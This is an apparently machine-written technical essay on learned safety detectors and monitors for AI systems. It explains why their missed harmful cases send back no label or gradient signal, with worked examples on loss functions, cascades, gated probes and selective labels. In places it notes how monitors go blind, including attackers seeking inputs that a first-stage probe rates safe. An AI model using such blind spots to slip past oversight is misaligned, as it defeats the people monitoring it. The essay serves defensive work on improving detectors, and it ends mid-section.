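# Learned safety detectors that cannot discover their own false negatives

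## Tracing whether a missed case sends back any signal

A safety detector is a machine-learning model that scores each case, and the surrounding system uses the score to decide whether to treat the case as harmful. The case may be a conversation with a chatbot, a sequence of actions by an AI agent, or a candidate answer produced during training. The detector may be a classifier that reads the text itself, a probe (a small model that reads the internal activations of a larger one), a monitor that follows what an agent does, or a reward model that scores another model's outputs so that training can favour the better ones. All of them flag some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. A false alarm reaches somebody who can see that it was false, but often nobody sees a harmful case that the detector missed. A detector that learns only from what its developers have seen can therefore go on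 missing the same cases for as long as it runs.

### What the team can count

Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain the simplest such model, logistic regression, in *Speech and Language Processing*. It multiplies each feature of a text by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a number z. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a probability p. Large neural detectors compute their features differently but usually end in the same two steps.

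The detector flags a case when its score is above a threshold. The textbook threshold is p = 0.5, but in practice teams tend to choose one based on how many alarms they can handle. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that screen exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of its comparisons use a threshold at which a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

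Suppose a detector processes 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 500, and 60 of those are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 999,460 | 999,500 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The 60 are true positives, the 440 are false positives (false alarms), the 999,460 are true negatives, and the 40 are false negatives (misses). Lowering the threshold slightly catches borderline misses, which score just below it, but not confident misses, which have scores that mark them as clearly harmless.

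Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 60%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors built on language models, instead uses the miss rate, the share of harmful cases that the detector misses, here 40%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, here 440 out of 999,900, or 0.044%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 0.01%.

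When attacks are rare, it is hard to choose a good threshold. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen non-attack 87.9% of the time. At a threshold set for 80% recall, and with attacks making up 2% of cases, only 7.6% of its alarms were correct. With the same threshold and a prevalence of 0.1%, that figure drops to 0.4%. *STRAL* (2026), which deals with screening security alerts, notes that a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false alerts for every million harmless events. A team that can check 500 cases a day has to set a high threshold, and so it misses more attacks.

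*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) instead sets the threshold to cap the probability of missing an unsafe sequence, and accepts more false alarms as a result. According to the paper, no known monitoring tool for language models already guaranteed such a cap. Calculating the threshold requires examples that someone has already confirmed are harmful, and the team in the example has only the ones it caught.

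That team reviews its alarms, meaning that a person or a stronger model judges each case and labels it. From 500 reviews, the team learns that 60 alarms were correct, a precision of 12%. It cannot work out recall because it doesn't know that there were 100 harmful exchanges in total. If there had been 4,060 that day and the detector had caught the same 60, recall would have been 1.5% instead of 60%, but the alarm queue would have looked the same.

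### Label signal and gradient signal

A missed case can send back two kinds of signal. A label signal is a new label recording that the detector missed the case. A gradient signal is a non-zero gradient from that case, which training uses to adjust the detector's parameters. The gradient is the rate at which the loss, a number that measures error, would change if each parameter moved slightly. Either signal can occur without the other. If a reviewer notes the miss in an incident log that no training run reads, there is a label signal but no gradient signal. If a team files a harmful exchange as harmless and trains on it, the exchange produces a gradient signal but no label signal, and training pushes the detector toward classifying similar exchanges as harmless.

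In the favourable situation, somebody has correctly labelled every case in a fixed data set, and the team trains with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no classifiers. For a harmful case this loss is −log p, where p is the probability the detector assigns to the case being harmful, so it does not depend on the decision threshold. Birchfield (2026) points out in *Introduction to Computer Vision* that the loss grows without bound as p approaches zero, and that it changes smoothly with p, not only at the decision boundary.

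The gradient of the loss with respect to the score z is p − y, where y is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one. *Random Feature Representation Boosting* (2025) gives the derivation, which multiplies the derivative of the loss with respect to p, (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), by the derivative of the sigmoid, p(1 − p). A harmful case with p = 0.01 therefore has a gradient of −0.99, and training raises its score because it moves against the gradient.

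The same miss produces a very different gradient under other losses. The table gives the gradient with respect to z for three harmful cases that fall below a threshold of 0.5, under cross-entropy, squared error (p − y)², and a loss that counts misses.

| Probability p given to a harmful case | Cross-entropy loss | Gradient, cross-entropy | Gradient, squared error | Gradient, count of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
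| 0.4 (borderline miss) | 0.92 | −0.60 | −0.29 | 0 |
| 0.01 (confident miss) | 4.6 | −0.99 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 0.0001 (very confident miss) | 9.2 | −0.9999 | −0.0002 | 0 |

Under squared error, the gradient shrinks as the mistake gets worse, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at its ends. *Towards the Improvement of Automated Scientific Document Categorization by Deep Learning* (2017) gives this as the reason to pair the sigmoid with cross-entropy. The gradient of the number of misses is exactly zero, because a tiny change in a weight moves a missed case's score too little to cross the threshold, so the number stays the same.

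Ordinary cross-entropy training on a fully labelled set acts on misses, most strongly on the confident ones, but it may not remove them. *Tunable Sensitivity to Large Errors in Neural Network Training* (2016) notes that a single example's effect on the gradient is linear in the size of the prediction error, which means that no miss can contribute more than 1 to the gradient with respect to the score. A hundred similar harmless cases at p = 0.01 together contribute about as much in the opposite direction. If the detector's features do not separate the miss from these harmless cases, it can remain a miss after training.

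A miss has no corrective effect only if its label is missing or false, or if a hard decision inside the training procedure discards the case's loss. Counting misses is one such decision. A fixed cut-off early in a system is another, if it determines which cases the later stages process and the training signal has to pass back through it. Replacing the cut-off with a smoothly varying random choice can restore a gradient there.

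Data cleaning can also involve hard decisions about which cases to keep. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) compared ten methods for training on partly wrong labels. Several of them leave out cases with a large loss, on the assumption that those cases are probably mislabelled. In one test, the researchers corrupted 20% of the labels in a set of skin-lesion images. Co-teaching, one of these methods, discarded every correctly labelled image of two minority classes early in training, and its accuracy on both was zero. Plain cross-entropy did better on most classes. A confident miss has a large loss by definition, and harmful exchanges are a small minority, so a safety team that cleaned its data this way could delete the correctly labelled examples it most needed.

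Unusual losses need to be checked individually because some look worse than they are. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues trained scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in an exchange, and its loss gives most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. A harmful exchange that the probe scores low from beginning to end still produces a large loss, because the weights for each exchange add up to one. The weighting only affects how that loss is divided among the tokens.

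### Four questions for each stage

Tracing a miss means choosing one harmful case that the detector would pass and following it through every stage of the pipeline: the data filter, the detector, the review queue, the label store, and the training run. Four questions apply at each stage.

1. Who would notice the miss?
2. Would anyone make a label for it?
3. Would that label enter the training set?
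4. Would the loss pass it to the parameters?

Whether people notice a detector's mistake depends on its effects. In tests of self-driving cars, according to *Failing to Learn* (2017), drivers flag false positives more easily because the car stops or swerves for an object that isn't there. A missed object often causes no such sudden movement. Over time, this difference in what people notice can change how a detector behaves. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) examined nine years of revisions to SigmaHQ, a public repository of hand-written rules for spotting cyberattacks. To reduce false alarms, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. A team that adjusts a learned detector in response to complaints about false alarms is under the same pressure as these maintainers,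 even though their rules were not trained.

Some misses come to light without any review. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) studied applications for bank accounts. A fraudster who gets an account eventually commits the fraud, so the bank learns of its misses. But it can't identify its false alarms, because it never learns whether an application it blocked was honest. When the researchers retrained models on blocked applications as though all of them were fraudulent, the real false-positive rate for one age group climbed from about 8% to 30%, while the validation data still showed the intended 5%. Bail has the same structure, as *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) explains, because a court finds out whether a defendant would return only if the judge releases that person.

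*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) starts from the fact that insurers observe fraud only in the claims they investigate. Fraud in any other claim sends back no signal. Most safety detectors have the same problem, because a user who asked for harmful help and received it has no reason to complain.

Someone may still notice a case that the detector missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company observed during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, and that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The signal came from people who were watching the model's work. The company paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations and add monitoring of the model's whole course of action.

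The question about labels is separate, because noticing a missed case takes less work than labelling it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) observes that supervised safety methods depend on labels for the unsafe cases that occur in deployment, and that developers rarely have all of these labels. The source of the labels also matters. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores from a larger classifier instead of the labels from their synthetic data, and found that either source gave similar performance. But if the larger classifier rates a harmful exchange as harmless, training on its scores teaches the probe to do the same.

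The label must then reach the training set. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system in which one component trains on recently flagged transactions that investigators have checked. A safety team that retrained only on this kind of data would have one-sided feedback, meaning it would see the true label only for cases the detector flags. In the running example, each day would add 60 confirmed harmful exchanges, 440 confirmed harmless ones and none of the 40 misses. If anything, the 440 harmless exchanges would push the detector towards flagging less. More data of the same kind may not help. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) proved in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* that, for a class of simple models, a learner that retrains only on its own positive predictions may never correct itself.

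The table applies the four questions to six common set-ups. In the last row, the policy is the model whose outputs the reward model scores.

| Set-up | Who would notice? | Label made? | In the training set? | Passed to the parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labelled set | The labellers, for every case in the set | Yes | Yes | Yes, under cross-entropy |
| Retraining on reviewed alarms | Nobody; reviewers see only alarms | No | No | No |
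| Two-stage cascade | Nobody, if stage one passes the case | No | No | No; a hard cut-off also blocks the gradient |
| Keyword-filtered data set | Nobody, if the case lacks the keywords | No | No | No |
| Unflagged cases used as negatives | Nobody | Yes, a false one: "harmless" | Yes | Yes, in the wrong direction |
| Reward model trained on a policy's own samples | Raters, if the policy produces the case while they are labelling | Only for sampled outputs | Only for sampled outputs | Yes, for labelled outputs |

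The top row applies only to cases in the set. Once the detector is running, the four answers for a new kind of harm that the labellers never saw are the same as those for a case that passes an unreviewed filter.

A cascade runs a detector that needs little compute on every exchange, and one that needs more on whatever the first flags. In the production system of Cunningham and colleagues, the first detector, a probe, escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system refused 0.05%. At a million exchanges a day, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, with the other 945,000 or so exchanges judged by the probe alone. However accurate the second stage is, it cannot catch a harmful exchange that the probe doesn't escalate. The developers can still train the probe on labelled synthetic exchanges. For an earlier cascade, they also set the first threshold so that it flagged the vast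 majority of examples from internal red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards. Both signals come from outside the live traffic and cover only the kinds of harm that somebody has already written down.

Using unflagged cases as negatives is the only set-up in the table that makes the detector worse. It provides 999,500 free labels, of which only 40 are wrong, so the error looks negligible. But for those 40, y is now 0 and the gradient is p, which is 0.4 for a borderline miss and 0.01 for a confident one. Retraining therefore lowers scores most for the misses that were closest to being caught, and turns them into confident misses.

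Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) faced a milder form of this problem in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*. They wanted to identify the false alarms of agent monitors, which made up between 39.4% and 57.9% of all alarms in their tests, and their reference data were safe runs that the monitor had passed. They warn that learning directly from such a selection risks reproducing the monitor's decision pattern, and they built corrections for this. Their reference runs had at least been verified as safe, whereas a team that skips verification adds false labels to the biased selection.

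### Planting a known miss

A trace on paper describes how the pipeline's builders believe it works. Testers can check it by planting an exchange that reviewers agree is harmful but that the detector scores below the threshold. They insert the exchange where live traffic enters, without its label, and keep its identifier in a separate record so that reviewers treat it like any other case. They then look for it at each later stage, checking whether it reached the review queue, whether the store has a label for it and which one, and whether it is in the next training set.

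If the case gets that far, a tester can compute the gradient of the loss for that case alone and check whether it is zero. The tester can then train the detector twice, from the same starting point and with the same random seed, once with the planted case and once without it, and compare the scores. The run without the case is necessary because retraining shifts every score a little for reasons unrelated to the case. One exchange in a million may move the score too little to measure, in which case planting a few dozen similar exchanges will work better.

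A useful test plants both a borderline miss and a confident miss, because a pipeline that sends near-threshold cases to reviewers will catch only the borderline one. Where the case enters the pipeline matters just as much. If a developer adds a harmful case directly to the training set with its correct label, the test shows only whether the loss function works, and under cross-entropy it nearly always will. If the case enters at the start of the pipeline and its score is lower after retraining than in the comparison run, the pipeline has probably labeled it harmless.

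## Repairing a hard cut-off with stochastic relaxation

A fixed cut-off inside a detection system can block the training signal even when an example is correctly labelled. Suppose a developer wants to train a two-stage cascade as a single model, so that an error in the final verdict adjusts both detectors. The first detector gives a very low score to an exchange that is correctly labelled as harmful. The cascade lets the exchange through and the loss is large, but the first detector's parameters don't change.

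Stochastic relaxation replaces the fixed cut-off with a random decision whose probability varies smoothly with the score. This restores a gradient, but the gradient is very small for the cases the detector gets most wrong.

### Why a step passes back no gradient

Let z be the first detector's score before the sigmoid, and t the threshold. The gate h equals 1 if z is above t, in which case the exchange goes on to the second detector, and 0 otherwise. Write L₁ for the loss when the gate opens and L₀ for the loss when it stays shut. The loss is then

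L = h·L₁ + (1 − h)·L₀

and the chain rule gives its gradient with respect to any parameter θ of the first detector, as far as θ acts through the gate:

dL/dθ = (L₁ − L₀) × dh/dz × dz/dθ.

The middle factor, the derivative of h, is zero for almost every score. A derivative is the limit of [h(z + ε) − h(z)]/ε as ε shrinks towards zero. For an exchange 6 units below the threshold, h is 0 at both z and z + ε for every ε smaller than 6, so the ratio is zero. For an exchange above the threshold, h is 1 at both points and the ratio is again zero. The ratio grows without limit only at z = t, and a score almost never lands exactly there. L₁ − L₀ is therefore almost always multiplied by zero, however serious the miss. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) makes the same observation about the derivative of artificial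 neurons with a binary output.

### A gate that opens at random

Now let the gate open with probability

q = σ((z − t)/τ),

where σ is the sigmoid and τ, the temperature, sets how gradually the probability rises. A score exactly at the threshold opens the gate half the time. As τ approaches zero, the rule turns back into the hard cut-off.

A single random decision is still a jump, but the average over many decisions is smooth. The expected loss is q·L₁ + (1 − q)·L₀. The derivative of the sigmoid is q(1 − q), and dividing the score by τ contributes a factor of 1/τ, so

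dE[L]/dz = (L₁ − L₀) · q(1 − q)/τ.

Bengio, Léonard and Courville derive this formula for a temperature of 1. If the exchange is harmful and the second detector would catch it, L₁ is smaller than L₀, the gradient is negative, and training raises the score. If the exchange is harmless and each escalation adds a small penalty for computing time, L₁ is larger than L₀ and training lowers the score.

The table sets the loss at 1 for a missed harmful exchange and 0 for a caught one.

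| Distance below the threshold | Gate opens, τ = 1 | Gradient, τ = 1 | Gate opens, τ = 3 | Gradient, τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (borderline miss) | 1 time in 2.6 | −0.235 | 1 time in 2.2 | −0.083 |
| 6 (confident miss) | 1 time in 404 | −0.0025 | 1 time in 8 | −0.035 |
| 12 (very confident miss) | 1 time in 163,000 | −0.000006 | 1 time in 56 | −0.006 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 makes the gradient for the exchange 6 units below the cut-off about 14 times larger, but still less than half the gradient for the borderline miss at the same temperature. Raising it further adds little, because higher temperatures also flatten the sigmoid. The gradient for the lower exchange peaks at about 0.037, near a temperature of 3.9, and then declines.

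Ordinary cross-entropy gives a much stronger training signal when applied directly to the first detector. With the threshold at p = 0.5, a harmful exchange whose logit is 6 below the threshold has a cross-entropy gradient of −0.9975, about 27 times the size of the largest gradient the random gate can deliver. A developer who has the correct label should therefore train the first detector on it directly, bypassing the gate. Relaxation is more useful when the developer can only measure the outcome of the whole system, or wants the first detector to learn which cases are worth a second check.

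*SecondOpinion* (2026), a system for analysing medical images, combines the two approaches. A gate determines whether an image needs a second, more thorough stream of analysis. In the first phase of training, both streams process every image and the gate stays frozen because there is no reliable record yet of when the first stream is right. In the second phase, the gate is trained with cross-entropy on labels for whether the first stream's answer was correct. The final prediction blends the two streams, which lets gradients through, and separate losses keep both streams learning even when the gate is nearly fully open or shut. This training requires the right answer for every image.

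Live traffic offers no such answers, so opening a gate provides no training signal unless a later stage supplies a correct label. If the team records a loss of zero for cases behind a shut gate, the expected loss is q·L₁. Because ordinary losses are never negative, training can lower it only by closing the gate. It would work better to give a reward for each harmful exchange that a later stage confirms, a small penalty for every escalation, and neither for cases that aren't escalated. Even then, if the second detector wrongly passes a harmful exchange, the escalation will count as wasted and training will push the score down. A team could instead send randomly chosen unflagged cases to human reviewers, which needs no gradient through the gate.

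### Estimating the gradient from samples

A single gate has only two outcomes, so a developer who can run the second stage on every training case can calculate the gradient exactly. This becomes impractical when the second stage takes a lot of compute or when the system has many gates, since N gates have 2ᴺ combinations of settings. The developer then has to estimate the gradient from sampled decisions. An estimator is biased if its average over many samples differs from the true gradient, and its variance measures how much individual estimates scatter.

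The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, multiplies the observed loss by (h − q)/τ. With probability q the gate opens and the estimate is (1 − q)L₁/τ. With probability 1 − q it stays shut and the estimate is −q·L₀/τ. The average of the two is q(1 − q)(L₁ − L₀)/τ, which is the gradient derived above, so the estimator is unbiased. It uses only the loss from the later stage, so a person can perform that stage.

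The difficulty is the gradient estimate's high variance. At temperature 1, the exchange 6 units below the threshold is caught in about one trial out of 404. If a catch earns a credit of 1 and nothing is recorded otherwise, the estimate is −0.9975 in that trial and zero in the other 403. The standard deviation is about 20 times the size of the average, so the developer would need around 40,000 trials to estimate the gradient to within 10%.

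Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the loss leaves the estimate's average unchanged and can reduce its variance. Bengio, Léonard and Courville derive the constant that reduces it most. For a single gate and a single case, this constant removes the variance, but calculating it requires both L₁ and L₀, and a team that knew both would not need an estimate.

The straight-through estimator makes a hard decision in the forward pass and ignores the step in the backward pass. In its simplest form, it sets dh/dz to 1. Bengio and colleagues credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and note that the estimator is clearly biased. Its gradient has the right sign for a single layer of gates, but not necessarily after passing through several layers. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that some researchers use the name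 for this crude substitution and others for a more principled approximation for random binary units. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the slope of the sigmoid.

The choice between the simple form and the variant matters a great deal for confident misses. The simple form gives the exchange 6 units below the cut-off a gradient of L₁ − L₀ = −1, about 405 times the true value at temperature 1. An exchange 12 units below the cut-off also gets −1. The variant restores the sigmoid's slope, so the signal is weak again. The simple form's bias therefore helps the cases that get little gradient from relaxation. However, to know what would have happened had the gate opened, the developer must run the second stage on cases that the gate held back, and must have their labels.

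Gumbel-softmax makes the decision itself continuous. In *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) add random noise to each option's score and then apply a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. With two options, the result is a gate that opens by a fraction y between 0 and 1. A separate temperature, λ, controls how close y is to 0 or 1. Because y changes smoothly with the score, the ordinary chain rule applies.

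The bias arises because a gate that is 3% open differs from a gate with a 3% chance of opening. According to *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021), the estimator is unbiased for the softened problem but biased for the original one. Lowering λ reduces the bias but raises the variance. Jang and colleagues start with a high λ and lower it during training. In the simulations of *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), a λ of 0.5 kept both bias and variance reasonable, though the paper cautions that each application may need its own setting.

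A hybrid method makes a hard choice in the forward pass and uses the Gumbel-softmax gradient in the backward pass. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) proves a bound on the hybrid's bias with a term that does not vanish as the temperature λ goes to zero, so lowering λ alone may not eliminate the bias.

| Method | Bias | Variance | What the later stage must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | None | None | The loss with the gate open and with it shut |
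| Score function | None | High | The loss of whichever outcome occurred |
| Straight-through | Yes, but the right sign for one layer | Low | A run on every case, including those held back |
| Gumbel-softmax | Grows with λ | Grows as λ shrinks | A run on every case, and a loss that makes sense for a partly open gate |

The estimators rank differently on different tasks. Jang and colleagues tested them on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using networks with binary random units. When the networks predicted the bottom half of a digit from the top half, the score function had a loss of 72.0, straight-through 58.9 and Gumbel-softmax 58.5. When they modelled whole images, straight-through had the highest loss at 116.0, compared with 112.2 for the score function and 105.0 for Gumbel-softmax.

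Newer methods have the same trade-off. The ReinMax estimator corrects part of the straight-through bias, but its estimates can vary more. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) report a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax in one network, against 2.7 for straight-through, and propose two modifications to reduce it.

### Gates that stay shut

*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons* (Bengio, 2013) considers a unit that outputs zero unless its input plus random noise is positive. A unit that is usually off receives no gradient most of the time, a failure that averages can hide. Now and then the noise switches it on, and what Bengio calls "an occasional gradient signal" can then draw it out of the off state if being on helped.

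Bengio also points out that a unit that is usually on has many chances to learn that it should be off, but a unit that is usually off has few chances to learn that it should be on and can stay off for a very long time. The same applies to a detector's gate. Fifty training examples of a new kind of harm, each 6 units below the threshold, would open a gate at temperature 1 about once in every eight passes through the training set. Any harmless exchanges that resemble them but score higher would open it more often, and each would push their shared features down.

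Bengio proposes monitoring how often each unit is on and raising its bias, the constant added to its input, whenever that rate falls below a target. In a cascade, this would mean lowering the threshold until the gate escalates, say, 5% of traffic. This keeps the gate from closing altogether but doesn't control which exchanges it escalates, so the entire 5% could be false alarms.

### From a soft gate back to a hard one

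Most teams will not want a deployed safety system that makes random decisions, so they train with a soft gate and then replace it with a hard threshold. This can undo what the training achieved. If 100 harmful exchanges all score 1 unit below the threshold, a soft gate at temperature 3 opens for each of them 42% of the time, so the training records show an average of 42 escalations, but the hard gate escalates none of them.

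Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, measured this kind of gap in logic-gate networks, where each node in the finished network computes one of 16 logical operations, such as AND or XOR. Soft training blends the outputs of all 16, while the finished network uses only the operation with the highest weight. Kim measured the gap as the difference in accuracy between the training rule and the hard choice, on a black-and-white version of MNIST. At temperature 2, the gap for soft blending reached 24 percentage points during training, and 40 points with Gumbel noise. Methods that used the hard choice in the forward pass and a smooth gradient only in the backward pass had no gap without noise, and a gap of at most 1.1 points with it.

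The two large figures are peaks. By the end of training the gaps had shrunk to 0.6 and 2.1 points, so the risk is greatest for a team that stops early. Kim attributes the gap to hedging, in which a blend of several operations can have a low loss although no single operation performs well. Performance then drops when the hard choice selects just one. The noise made hedging worse, which counts against an earlier theory that the noise closed the gap.

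When Kim combined hard choices during training with Gumbel noise at a temperature of 0.05, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 50%, because the sharp gradient reinforced whichever operation the noise happened to select early on. Without noise, hard choices kept accuracy above 97% at every temperature tested. A gate in a cascade has two settings instead of 16, so the accuracy gaps there are unlikely to be the same size. The benefit of training a system in the form in which it will run still seems likely to carry over.

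Teams can overlook the gap between the soft and hard versions of a detector if they only check the soft one. Ale, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Switchable Activation Networks*, train networks whose units have soft gates and later switch off every unit whose gate falls below a threshold. They warn that validation with the soft gates can show nearly perfect accuracy even when very few gates would pass that threshold. Teams should therefore measure a relaxed detector's recall and false-positive rate using the hard rule they will deploy.

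Closing the gap does not guarantee a good rule. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) notes that rounding every gate to its most likely setting need not give the best hard network, even if rounding loses no accuracy. A detector's builder can partly address this by choosing a new threshold after training. Bengio and colleagues did this in an experiment with 2,000 gates, of which they wanted 10% open. A threshold of 0.5 opened the wrong proportion, so they tuned it to open 10%. The straight-through estimator had the lowest test error in that experiment, at 1.39%. The score-function estimator had an error of 1.89% and needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for its gates than for the rest of the network.

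### The cascade in Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues use a hard gate in their production system but do not need to pass a gradient through it, because they train each stage separately on labelled exchanges. Each stage has its own loss, and they add the gate only when they combine the stages.

Anthropic's first cascade used two language models. The smaller one, about a third of the size of the other, escalated about 10% of traffic at the threshold Anthropic chose from red-team data. It still accounted for about 77% of the system's computation because it ran on all traffic. Anthropic's production system replaced the smaller model with a linear probe, which adds very little computation because it reads activations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has already computed while writing its answer. Anthropic estimates that the newer system adds roughly 1% in computation when applied to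 traffic from Claude Opus 4.0.

For the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the second classifier's score. A mildly elevated score from the second classifier may therefore not outweigh a low score from the probe.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same company, tested cascades that treated an input as harmless unless the first stage passed it to a stronger classifier. On a fixed test set, some of these cascades slightly outperformed the strong classifier alone. The researchers think this happened because the two stages made different mistakes, so the weak one screened out more false alarms than real attacks. They doubt that the advantage would survive an attacker who looks for inputs that the first stage rates as safe,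 since the strong classifier would never process them.

Choosing the threshold from red-team data moves the cut-off but doesn't change the scores, so it does little to catch an unfamiliar kind of attack that scores 6 units lower. A random gate would escalate some of those attacks, but it would also escalate harmless traffic, in an amount that depends on how that traffic scores. Suppose a system handles a million exchanges a day, and the 945,000 it doesn't escalate all score 6 units below the threshold. A random gate would escalate about 2,300 of them at temperature 1 and about 113,000 at temperature 3, which would triple the load on the second stage.

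### Weighting tokens instead of picking one

The probe's training has a milder form of the same problem. The probe scores every token, but the label applies to the whole exchange. In use, the system acts as soon as the score crosses the threshold, so the highest score determines the outcome. Training on the highest score alone would match this, but then only one token would receive a gradient. Cunningham and colleagues tried a loss of this kind, which uses the highest score so far at each position, and found that it sometimes made training difficult.

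Their preferred loss applies cross-entropy at every position and takes a weighted average. They first smooth the scores by averaging each with the 15 before it. The weight of position i is then

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ),

where zᵢ is the smoothed score and τ is 1. As τ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the highest-scoring position. A very large τ gives every position the same weight.

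The weighted loss trains a probe that can score an answer while the model is still writing it. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless passage, after which only one turns harmful. Plain cross-entropy labels the shared passage "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other, which pushes the probe's predicted probability of harm for that passage towards 0.5. Under the weighted loss, if the passage scores −3 and the harmful part +3, the passage has only about 0.25% of the weight, so the probe can keep scoring it as harmless with almost no increase in the loss. Because a single high score in a harmless exchange receives most of the weight, the loss also penalises false alarms heavily, which suits a system in which one flag stops the answer.

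The researchers tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data, with every probe set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe with neither smoothing nor weighting let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and combining them worked best, with an attack success rate of about 1.4% when the probe read all the model's layers. The combination also beat the highest-score loss and a version that phased that loss in. A smoothing window of around 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. These attacks were collected beforehand, so the comparison shows which loss works best for training on labelled exchanges but doesn't test how well each probe would withstand someone attacking it directly.

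The weighting has a drawback when the probe misses the harmful part, as in an exchange of three tokens with smoothed scores of −1, −2 and −6, where only the last token is harmful.

| Token | Score | Weight, τ = 1 | Weight, τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, harmless | −1 | 72.7% | 48.4% |
| Second, harmless | −2 | 26.8% | 37.7% |
| Third, harmful | −6 | 0.5% | 13.9% |

At temperature 1, training to raise the exchange's score mostly raises the scores of two harmless tokens. Other training data may correct this if the same two tokens also occur in harmless exchanges, because training on those exchanges lowers their scores. Once all three tokens score −6, the harmful one has a third of the weight. A temperature of 4 gives the harmful token more weight from the start but weakens the protection for shared passages. In the earlier example with scores of −3 and +3, the harmless passage would have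 18% of the weight instead of 0.25%.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a related problem with softmax weights. A probe that used them to combine token scores into one verdict flagged too many long texts. The proposed design uses only the highest-scoring token once deployed, but not always during training, so its builders also have to check for a gap between training with soft weights and deploying with a hard maximum.

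Anyone implementing the weighted loss should also check whether the training code differentiates the weights. If it treats them as constants, the gradient for token i in a harmful exchange is wᵢ(pᵢ − 1), where pᵢ = σ(zᵢ). The third token above then has a gradient of −0.005, so training raises its score slightly, as it should. If the code differentiates the weights, the gradient gains a second term, wᵢ(ℓᵢ − L)/τ, where ℓᵢ is the token's own loss and L is the weighted average. The third token's loss is 6.0 and the average is 1.55, so its total gradient becomes about +0.017. Training then lowers the harmful token's score, because taking weight away from it reduces the average loss faster than reducing the token's own loss would.

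## Reviewing cases that the detector did not flag

A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, so refusals add nothing to the data on which it trains its next model. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it also affects the bail decisions described earlier. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, note that it can entrench a mistake. If a model overestimates the risk of lending to one group, the bank lends to fewer people in that group and collects less of the evidence that could correct the estimate. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, writes that the problem also makes a new AI system hard to test, because the test data come from the decisions of the system the developers hope to improve.

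A monitor whose developers retrain it on reviewed alarms also has one-sided feedback, but the hidden error is of a different kind.

| Setting | The label appears only if | The error that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | the bank lends | refusing someone who would have repaid |
| Bail | the judge releases the defendant | jailing someone who would have returned |
| Spam filter | the filter delivers the message | putting a good message in the spam folder |
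| Monitor retrained on reviewed alarms | the monitor flags the exchange | letting a harmful exchange through |

The spam filter is nearly the opposite of the monitor, because its users see the spam it misses and can report it.

The bank has to risk its money to learn whether an applicant will repay, but the safety team can let an exchange through and have someone judge it afterwards. Exploration, meaning the review of some unflagged cases in order to learn from them, takes reviewers' time and intrudes somewhat on users' privacy, but it need not block anyone. Unlike the bank, the team can avoid one-sided feedback, which it gets because it reviews only flagged cases.

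Labels may already exist for some cases below a detector's threshold. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes comparing a model with human judges by using differences between the judges, because a lenient judge releases people whom a stricter one would have jailed. Similarly, when a detector runs at two thresholds, for example for two customers, alarms at the lower threshold supply labels for cases that the higher one lets through. These labels cover only cases scored between the two thresholds, so they exclude unsafe cases that the detector confidently scores as safe.

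### Why a greedy learner can stop too early

A greedy learner acts on its best current estimate and retrains on the labels it receives as a result. Jiang and colleagues use a simple construction to prove that such a learner may never correct itself.

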